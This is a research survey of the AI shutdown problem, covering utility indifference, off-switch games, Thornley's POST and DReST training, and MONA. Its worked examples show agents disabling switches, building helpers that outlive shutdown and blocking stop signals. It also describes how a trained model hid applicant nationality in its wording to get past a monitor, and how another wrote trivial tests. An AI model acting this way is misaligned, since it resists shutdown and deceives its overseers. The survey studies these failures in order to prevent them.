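### Crediting the agent with the deliveries it loses

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would have no reason to do this.

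Soares and colleagues express the idea with two utility functions. *U*ₙ represents the normal goal, and *U*ₛ rewards shutting down. The simplest combination applies *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and *U*ₛ if somebody does, but the agent's behavior then depends on how much a shutdown is worth. The delivery agent can disable its switch at a loss of half a delivery, which guarantees it 9.5. If a round that ends in shutdown counts as 7 parcels, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, so the agent disables it. If such a round counts as 20 parcels, the agent does better by provoking the operator into stopping it. A value of 10 removes both incentives until the operator adds more parcels to the job.

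Utility indifference replaces the fixed value with a correction that depends on the agent's action *a*:

*U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button,

*U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if somebody does,

where *f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*].

E means expected value. The first term of *f* gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a button press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from *U*ₛ. Its expected utility is then the same whether or not the button is pressed. If the operator stops the delivery agent after five parcels, the agent still scores 10.

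The correction sets *V* to zero in the inequality *d* × *V* > *c*, because shutdown no longer lowers the agent's own utility. The agent won't give up even a thousandth of a delivery to change the chance that somebody presses the button. Once somebody has pressed it, *f* is fixed and the agent can increase its utility only by doing what *U*ₛ rewards, so it shuts down.

### Planning as if nobody will press the button

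Soares and colleagues prove that until the button is pressed, such an agent acts exactly like a *U*ₙ-maximiser that believes the button will stay unpressed. This behaviour also causes the design's failures.

An agent with this outlook has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire comes loose, the delivery agent won't spend a second reconnecting it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, adds that an agent might find another use for the button's hardware. Carey was discussing a simpler form of indifference, but the formula above has the same problem, because any gain in *U*ₙ, however small, would justify dismantling the button.

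The agent also has no reason to make its successors obey a shutdown command. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely on command, but it won't if that takes the slightest extra effort. Giving runaway machines a low score in *U*ₛ doesn't help. Suppose the delivery agent builds a helper, *U*ₛ is 1 if everything stops and −100 if the helper carries on, and fitting the helper with a stop receiver means 0.01 fewer deliveries. With the receiver, the agent expects 9.99 whether or not anyone presses the button. Without it, the agent expects 10, because the correction added after a press rises to 110, which brings the total from −100 to 10.

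In a stranger failure, the agent arranges to have its button pressed when it is unlucky. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. E[*U*ₙ | no press] is then 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button for it.

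Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the correction differently might solve the problem with luck. They were less hopeful about successors, because compensating the agent for whatever it destroys is central to the method. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids the failure with successors but still makes the agent act on what amount to false beliefs and take bad gambles. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a later construction and claims that it can be applied to any goal. The paper also claims that the construction meets all the conditions on the button except obedient successors, which an extension addresses.

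Making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button does not remove its other instrumental goals. The delivery agent still has reason to avoid flat batteries and thieves, to acquire more vans, and to deceive people about anything that affects deliveries. It also pursues these goals as though nobody will ever stop it, which can make it worse at its job. For example, an operator who stops the agent one day in five would want it to deliver urgent parcels first, but the indifferent agent would leave them until last if that saved a little fuel.

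Laurent Orseau and Armstrong applied a related idea to learning algorithms and showed that some can be interrupted repeatedly without learning the wrong lesson from the interruptions. Clark notes that this guarantee covers particular algorithms and holds only in the limit of long training.

### The off-switch game

The delivery agent treats shutdown as a random event that happens one time in five. But an operator usually has a reason for shutting an agent down, and an agent that wants what the operator wants could learn from that decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a design based on this idea.

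It belongs to a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or the assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. In the cooperative version, the robot's final goal is to maximise the human's utility, which only the human knows, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does.

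In the off-switch game, a robot considers an action whose value to the human it doesn't know. It can act at once; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A perfectly informed human would allow the action only if it was good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot keeps its off switch working because it expects the human to use the switch well.

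If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting only if *e* is below 0.4. With equal stakes, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. The table shows how the comparison changes as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
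|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring to a perfectly rational human and loses by deferring to a less rational one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a related model: if the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about its goal.

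Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for the general trade-off. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to defer is

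Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

Here *π*′ measures how sharply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choices carry information. The second is what it would lose if the overruling were random.

Designers can't just make the robot's uncertainty, *σ*, very large. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

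According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when it is helping a perfectly rational human, because the human can look unreliable to a robot that knows more. Letting the two exchange limited messages can, surprisingly, make the robot defer less.

### Fully updated deference

In the basic game, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only by waiting for the human's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. Suppose the robot in the first row of the table could disable its switch, study the human until it knew whether the action was good, and then decide for itself. If studying the human subtracted 0.5 from the expected value, the robot would expect 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, more than the 5 it expects from deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time.

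Yudkowsky turns this into a general objection in *updated deference*. An AI that is unsure of its final goal may accept that people know something about the goal that it doesn't, but it can usually do better by learning this from them and then pursuing the goal without them. Once it has "fully updated" on the available evidence, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee that point, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown so that it can act on what it learns.

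Making an AI permanently unsure of its goal doesn't seem to help. If the AI can't learn anything about its goal from people's behaviour, it has no reason to think they would pursue that goal better than it would. An AI that expects no more useful evidence will maximise the average of the goals it still considers possible, just as it would maximise a fixed goal. It also has a reason to stop its programmers from changing its learning rule, which is a form of goal-content integrity applied to the learning rule instead of the goal.

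An AI that disables its switch, learns exactly what people want and then does it would pose little danger. The objection matters if the AI's rule for learning leads it to the wrong goal. Soares and colleagues had already given an example in 2015, in which programmers tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction but leave it uncertain about what satisfies them. The AI will try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

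*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays an argument between Russell and Yudkowsky about this. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero at the start. Otherwise it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. He added that if the closest goal it could learn differed from the true one by 0.1%, people might still get 99.9% of what they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

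Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected any learning rule people can currently write down to end up far from human values. He added that even an AI with a perfect rule wouldn't let people switch it off, though nobody would need to.

They disagree mainly about how wrong the learning rule is likely to be. Russell's reply is good if the true goal, or something very close to it, is one the AI considers. But people want an off switch largely in case the designers have made a mistake, and they could have made the mistake of leaving out the true goal.

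In Carey's example of such a mistake, an AI knows the human's reward except for one unknown number, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer has also made a sign error in the reward, and the AI doesn't know that this is possible. When the unknown number is 1, one action brings the human a loss of 50, but the faulty AI values it at +54. The AI takes this action whatever the human says, even if told to shut down, because the instruction can inform it only about the unknown number, not the sign. This happens in 5% of cases and lowers the human's average result by 2.5. Since the human can gain at most 2 in the other cases, the overall average is negative.

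Hard-coding the AI to obey the shutdown instruction raises the human's average result to 0.9. But if the AI can reach its goal by a route that avoids the button, it takes that route and the loss returns. Carey concludes that designers should prefer to make shutdown depend on one small, verified module rather than on the entire reward and prior being right.

### Neth's objections

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI may refuse to defer to people even if we assume it maximises what they want.

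His example adapts one of Russell's. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice always answers correctly, she says yes 90% of the time, to bookings worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. But her answer might not reflect what she wants, because the line is bad or because she is deceiving Rob or herself. If the probability of that is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

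Rob still values information here. If he could hear Alice's answer and then do as he liked, listening would never make him worse off. But at an error rate of 2%, he would book regardless of her answer. Deferring is different because it commits him to following her answer.

One reply is that Rob is right not to ask, because he is serving Alice's interests as well as he can and, as the example of the toddler in the car shows, deference isn't always desirable. Neth agrees that this sounds acceptable if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers adopted the off-switch game because they couldn't specify the right reward, and specifying the right beliefs about people's preferences is presumably just as hard.

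Neth's other objection is that an AI may not value learning at all. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the standard Bayesian rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can prefer to avoid information, because it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should allow for some chance of getting it wrong. Even a tiny chance of error means there is at least one situation in which the agent should refuse free information.

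Neth has shown that the off-switch game doesn't guarantee deference, though he says AI agents may well defer most of the time. He thinks this isn't good enough, since one failure could be irreversible and he sees no reason to expect failures to be extremely rare. The hotel example is a mild case, however, because the worst booking is only 10 worse than no booking. Asking was therefore never worth much, and a few wrong answers were enough to make it not worthwhile.

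### A shutdown request as evidence of danger

When the stakes are higher, the same reasoning can favour deference. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is a credible sign that carrying on could be catastrophic. He compares an agent to his dog, which prefers to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. An agent may similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if somebody asks it to.

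Suppose an agent values a plan at +10 if it goes well and −1,000 if it causes a disaster, and puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand. The plan is worth about 9 on average. Then the operator asks the agent to stop. If operators do this 99% of the time when a disaster is coming and 5% of the time when it isn't, the request raises the agent's estimate of the chance of disaster to about 1.9%. The plan is now worth about −10 on average, so the agent prefers to stop, even though the operator is 98% likely to be mistaken. This operator's false-alarm rate is four times the error rate that was enough to make Rob ignore Alice.

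The result depends on the agent's values and initial beliefs. If the agent counts the disaster as −100, or initially gives it a chance of one in ten thousand, the agent carries on. Thorstad says his opponents must therefore assume that an agent will badly misunderstand human preferences or care little about them, even when people state them emphatically. He says they haven't defended this assumption. He is right that it needs a defence, but his reply doesn't help much with the kind of agent that most needs an off switch. Carey's faulty AI counts the human's loss as a gain, so a warning about that loss gives it no reason to stop.

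The assistance game also requires an agent that is already trying to maximise somebody's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* describes making such an agent as a difficult open problem. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* points out that the usual way of training neural networks has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about a human's goals. Russell replied that future systems may combine neural networks with parts that people can program directly.

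When the design does work, the premise that the agent learns nothing from the operator's decision no longer holds. The agent still has reason to avoid accidents, gather resources and improve itself, since all of these help it serve people. It also gains a new instrumental goal of finding out what people want. This is mostly welcome, but Neth worries that an agent might instead change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and the off switch would not protect people if this left them unwilling to use it.

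### Ranking obedience above the task

A third design ranks the agent's objectives instead of compensating the agent or relying on its uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate utility functions, from highest priority to lowest: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects (measured by a version of attainable utility preservation), and doing the task. The weights differ so much that no gain in the task can make up for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, the best policy always waits for the human, however well informed or error-prone the human is.

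This removes the premise that the agent places too little value on obeying. Like any fixed penalty, the weights work only if the task's value has a known upper limit. The agent also waits for approval even when it is almost certain to be right, so its users lose some of the benefit of having an autonomous agent. Nayebi extends the result to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents, with a limit on the chance of failure. That limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned the five functions, so training still has to teach it what counts as deferring and what counts as a lie.

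*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that strict priorities of this kind are necessary but not sufficient, because an AI also needs uncertainty in order to defer, as well as incomplete preferences.

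## Removing the preference for running longer

The delivery agent disables its switch because it prefers finishing the round to being stopped. Utility indifference cancels that preference by adjusting the agent's utilities, and Nayebi's ranking outweighs it. Elliott Thornley wants to train agents that never have the preference. His proposal grew out of a theorem about when agents interfere with their shutdown buttons. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves the theorem from assumptions that most designers would find hard to give up.

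### Leave, prevent or cause

The theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects somebody to press it with some probability. Trying to prevent a press lowers that probability, trying to cause one raises it, and the choice affects nothing else. For the delivery agent, the chance of a press might be 20% if it leaves the switch alone, zero if it disables the switch and 100% if it presses the switch itself.

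Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step in each possible situation, and evaluates its present options accordingly.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
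- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it would also prefer a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome in which somebody presses the button. This result depends mostly on the last assumption, because preventing a press moves probability from one outcome to the other.

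This is the inequality *d* × *V* > *c* with *c* set to zero, except that the theorem needs only an order of preference, not a number for *V*. Unlike the counting theorems, it also applies to a single agent with given preferences. Another of Thornley's theorems covers cases where the agent must give something up to manipulate the button. Any agent that sometimes gives up a little now for more later will, in some cases, accept an early loss to manipulate the button later, and more patient agents accept larger losses. Long jobs require patience, so the same trait that makes an agent useful for them also makes it harder to shut down.

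Developers could try to build an agent that violates one of the six assumptions. One assumption is that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, and an agent that didn't would be useless. Armstrong's utility indifference violates the first assumption, but it has the problems that Soares and colleagues found. Training the agent to be averse to manipulating the button would violate the third, but Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm that the aversion was general and strong enough, because manipulation is so hard to define.

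The theorem has no consequences for an agent that prefers neither outcome, and this is the gap that Thornley uses.

### Lacking a preference without being indifferent

An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Slightly improving one option distinguishes the two cases.

Suppose the delivery agent is indifferent between a round that ends after five parcels and a full round of ten. If the operator adds an eleventh parcel, the agent prefers the full round, so it disables the switch. If the operator removes a parcel instead, the agent prefers to be stopped and may press the switch itself. Indifference therefore keeps the agent from interfering with the switch only while it values the two rounds exactly equally.

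A preferential gap survives such changes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) illustrates this with ice cream. Thornley might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though he would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. His preferences are incomplete, and no single utility scale can represent them, because pistachio would need the same number as two flavours with different numbers.

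Thornley's 2024 paper shows that indifference would do little to help an agent with complete preferences. A research agent might be able to discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer at each length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30, it has a reason to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button.

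A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they leave an agent open to exploitation. Someone holding mint with chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. An agent that foresaw this might fill in its missing preferences and lose the safety property. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by never accepting plain mint after giving up mint with chips. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices affect present ones in this way. Thornley thinks their objection hardly matters for engineering as long as developers can train agents to stick to such plans.

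### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Under Thornley's design, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent has many preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however much better one of them is. A trajectory is the agent's whole history of states and actions up to its shutdown. Preference is defined by behaviour here, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

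This sounds dangerous, because an agent that chose at random between disabling its switch and leaving it alone would sometimes disable it. But outside simple games, an agent rarely gets to choose exactly how long it will run. Each option leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a later one. For choices of this kind, Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule he calls Neutrality+. The agent chooses X over Y if

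Σ *u*(X | *l*) > Σ *u*(Y | *l*),

where both options leave the same lengths possible, the sums run over those lengths *l*, and *u*(X | *l*) is the utility the agent expects from X if it runs for length *l*. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the option in question. Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out, although *u* can include a fixed weight for each length. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing them.

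Suppose disabling the switch reduces the delivery agent's chance of being stopped early from 20% to 1%, but takes time worth half a delivery whether or not the agent finishes the round.

| Option | Deliveries if stopped early | Deliveries if not stopped | Expected deliveries | Sum under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Disable the switch | 4.5 | 9.5 | 9.45 | 14 |

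An agent that maximises expected deliveries disables the switch, but an agent that follows Neutrality+ leaves it alone. With 100 parcels, the sums are 150 and 149, so the Neutrality+ agent still leaves the switch alone. A fixed penalty failed in that case because the gain from tampering grew with the size of the job.

In the inequality, utility indifference sets *V* to zero, while Neutrality+ makes the agent disregard *d*. Unlike an indifferent agent, one that follows Neutrality+ still takes into account the round that ends early, so it has a reason to deliver urgent parcels first. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment but could still plan for an early death.

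However, the protection depends on *c*. If disabling the switch took no time, the two sums would be equal and the rule would not stop the agent from doing it. Most ways of resisting shutdown take some effort, but possibly very little.

Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case training fails both to make an agent want what people want and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. It should work even on an agent whose only preference between runs of the same length is for more paperclips.

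### A reward for varying the length

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tested a method for training this pattern of choice, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), on simple agents in one gridworld. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied it to neural networks in many gridworlds and to language models.

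In each grid, an agent collects coins before its time runs out, and it can press a button to get more time. In one example, the agent has two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2. Pressing the button gives it a third move, which lets it reach a coin worth 4 instead.

The agent plays each grid 32 times in a row without remembering what it did before. In run number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

*r*(*c*) = *λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

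Here *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of its chosen length, so the best short run and the best long run both count as 1, which removes the advantage of running longer. The other factor discourages the agent from choosing the same length repeatedly. In that factor, *k* is the number of available lengths, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and *λ* is a constant below 1.

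Suppose there are two lengths, *λ* is 0.9, and the agent chose the long run in all of its first ten runs. In the eleventh, another long run multiplies its coins by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while a short run multiplies them by about 1.69. An agent with a memory could alternate between the two lengths. Without one, the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises the expected total over more than one run gets the highest possible score on two measures. The first is

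Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) log₂ Pr(*L* = *l*),

where Pr(*L* = *l*) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*. With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The second measure is

Usefulness = Σ Pr(*L* = *l*) × E(*C* | *L* = *l*) / max E(*C* | *L* = *l*),

where *C* is the value of the coins collected, with later coins discounted. It gives the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run.

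Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids based on designs that were not in the training set. A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In tasks such as writing a policy memo, these models had to choose between a better and a worse result at each of two lengths. The table compares the gridworld agents with agents trained on an ordinary reward for coins, and the language models with the same models before DReST training.

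| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Gridworld, A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The DReST agents' higher Usefulness on new gridworlds surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents had scored higher on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids. If so, an ordinary agent trained with some other source of randomness might do just as well on new grids.

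Playing each grid 32 times could have made training much slower, but the DReST agents overtook the ordinary agents in test Usefulness within the first tenth of training. But in an earlier experiment, a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, took significantly longer to reach maximum Usefulness with DReST than with an ordinary reward.

### Paying to put off a shutdown

Choosing at random between two lengths is only a step towards the goal, which is an agent that won't accept lower scores to make a later shutdown more likely. The revised *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests for this with 500 prompts unlike those used in training. In one, a model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a later one, with a score of 9. It can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but its scores then fall to 3 and 8. Doing so raises the expected score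 from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score at both lengths, so an agent that maximises its expected score would do it and an agent that follows Neutrality+ would not.

DReST training reduced the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% in Qwen and from 42% to 23% in Llama. The share of prompts on which paying was the more likely choice fell from 59% to under 1% in Qwen and from 53% to zero in Llama. The second result is impressive, but language models usually sample their answers instead of always giving the most likely one, so the trained Qwen would still pay about 30% of the time, which is far from safe.

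These results are better evidence than an earlier test of Llama-3.2-3B. In that test, training reduced how often the model influenced a human overseer to gain more time, from 91% to 47%. But the training had taught the model to choose at random, which might alone explain a rate close to 50%. In the newer test, both models ended well below 50%.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports control tests, in which Qwen and Llama responded differently. Qwen favoured changing the shutdown time when this improved the score at every length, and was close to indifferent when the change carried no penalty. This near-indifference is what the theory predicts, and confirms that the protection depends on resistance carrying a penalty. Llama was reluctant to change the time even when doing so improved the score at every length. It may have learned a cruder rule, closer to leaving shutdown alone. That could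 be safer in some situations, but it isn't the preference the researchers were trying to teach.

These results come from small grids and multiple-choice questions, and Cullen and colleagues name the simplicity of their agents and environments as a limitation. They also acknowledge that POST might be as hard to instil robustly as good values. Thornley expects otherwise because trainers can easily observe how long a run lasts and so reward the right behaviour accurately, whereas recognising every form of manipulation is much harder.

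### Preferences after a request to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. If the agent takes the request as a sign of danger, it may come to prefer that somebody presses the button. The theorem then still applies, but it implies that the agent will help with the shutdown. The request also becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent between ignoring a request and honouring it, so it would break the third assumption.

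Thorstad accepts that developers may struggle to train a special aversion to manipulating buttons. He replies that they need this aversion only if their agents are otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop, and the theorem doesn't show that agents are disposed this way.

He is right, but a willingness to obey requests protects people only if the requests arrive. The delivery agent could cover its receiver in the morning, before anyone has thought of stopping it. An agent that really cared about its operator's wishes wouldn't do this either, but Thornley's proposal is a backup for cases where the attempt to build such an agent has failed. He and Thornley disagree mainly about how likely those cases are, and so about how much performance is worth giving up to guard against them.

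### The price of neutrality

Thorstad argues that making an agent neutral about how long it runs greatly reduces what it achieves. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, and a longer game lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral agent does so only half the time, even if the longer game is worth far more. If the short game yields 2 and the long one 100, the neutral agent averages 51. It still gets a perfect Usefulness score, because that measure compares each run only with other runs of the same length.

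Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which says that you shouldn't pay because you will be better off having kept the money whether or not you go to jail. The argument leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely, and the neutral agent similarly ignores its influence on how long it runs.

Cullen and colleagues concede that the expected number of coins is closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but they reject it as a measure because an agent could score well on it only by always choosing the longer run. They want to remove the preference for longer runs, so the safety tax in this game is deliberate.

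Thornley's theory suggests another reply, that deployed agents would seldom face such a game. When every option leaves several lengths possible, an agent that follows Neutrality+ works as well as it can at each length instead of choosing at random. It gives up only the benefit of making sacrifices to run longer. In the mayor's speech example, its expected score is 6 instead of 6.5. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested how useful such agents are in the ordinary sense.

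The loss could be much larger. An agent would not spend a minute preventing a nearly certain shutdown, even if it could then do another year of useful work. An operator who wants the extra year can leave the agent on, so the loss occurs mainly in jobs where nobody is available to decide. Developers would also have to be careful about what counts as a shutdown. The delivery agent would have no reason to spend time recharging if a flat battery counted as a shutdown, but it would have one if a flat battery counted as time spent idle.

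### Resources within a fixed length

The design removes the agent's reason to use resources to run longer, but the other instrumental goals remain. Suppose plenty of parcels are waiting, and the delivery agent can spend the time it takes to make one delivery on taking a faster van from another depot. The van doubles its pace, so it makes eight deliveries in the time it previously needed for five, and 18 in the time it needed for ten. The sum under Neutrality+ rises from 15 to 26, so the agent takes the van. For the same reason, it would resist an operator who tried to take the van back without switching the agent off.

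Retraining raises a similar problem. Thornley aims only for agents that allow shutdown, whereas corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues define it, also includes accepting changes. Changing the agent's goal while it was running would not end its trajectory, so the agent could have the usual reason to protect its goal. Developers would therefore need to shut the agent down before changing its goal.

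The helper that defeated earlier patches is a problem here too. Building it takes time worth 0.7 of a delivery and guarantees 9.3 deliveries whether or not the operator stops the agent. Added across those two cases, that makes 18.6 deliveries, against 15 without the helper, so an agent that counts every parcel delivered will build it. In the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a participant who appears to be one of the authors granted that POST offers no guarantee against this. The participant added that the easiest helper to make is a copy, which would be neutral about its own shutdown, and that the agent would give up nothing to hide its helpers from people who might shut it down early. The operator would probably notice the helpers, but would then have several machines to switch off.

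Resource acquisition therefore remains an instrumental goal, although it no longer gives the agent a reason to delay shutdown. An agent that wants paperclips would still take whatever helps it make them until somebody stopped it, and it could do a lot of damage even if it ran only briefly.

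## Limiting time horizon, optimisation and available actions

Thornley's agent would still take the faster van, because the van helps it however long it runs. Taking the van and disabling the switch both also depend on the agent looking far enough ahead to benefit, searching hard for the best option, and being able to carry that option out. Designers can limit any of these without changing the final goal, and doing so may weaken several instrumental goals at once.

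### Approval in place of later rewards

The extreme version of Fourie's call for shorter horizons is to set the discount factor *γ* to 0, so that the agent counts only the reward for its present step. Such an agent would leave the switch alone, but it also wouldn't load the van, because loading a parcel earns no immediate reward.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that keeps the short horizon and gets the foresight from somewhere else. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent maximises

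*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Loading the van now earns approval, because the operator can see what it is for.

Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the reward for the ninth parcel back to every earlier action that made the delivery possible, whether or not anyone understands the connection. Suppose the delivery agent happens to drive through a long tunnel at the hour when the operator usually sends the stop signal. The tunnel blocks the signal, so the agent finishes more rounds and training strengthens the habit. Under MONA, the later parcels add nothing to the reward for entering the tunnel, and an operator who sees only a longer route gives it a low rating, even without realising that the tunnel blocks the signal.

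Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can influence its reward through that thing. Under MONA, the action can influence reward only through its immediate result and the reward and approval given for it. In ordinary training, it can also do so through every later state and reward. An agent trained with MONA can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, for example by describing the tunnel as a short cut.

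### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which cheating takes at least two steps. They compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same right answer. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

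In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model hid the nationality in the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score barely moved, and was about the best possible for a model that ignored nationality.

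The loan experiment provides less evidence about approval than about the short horizon. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the results hardly changed. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention it.

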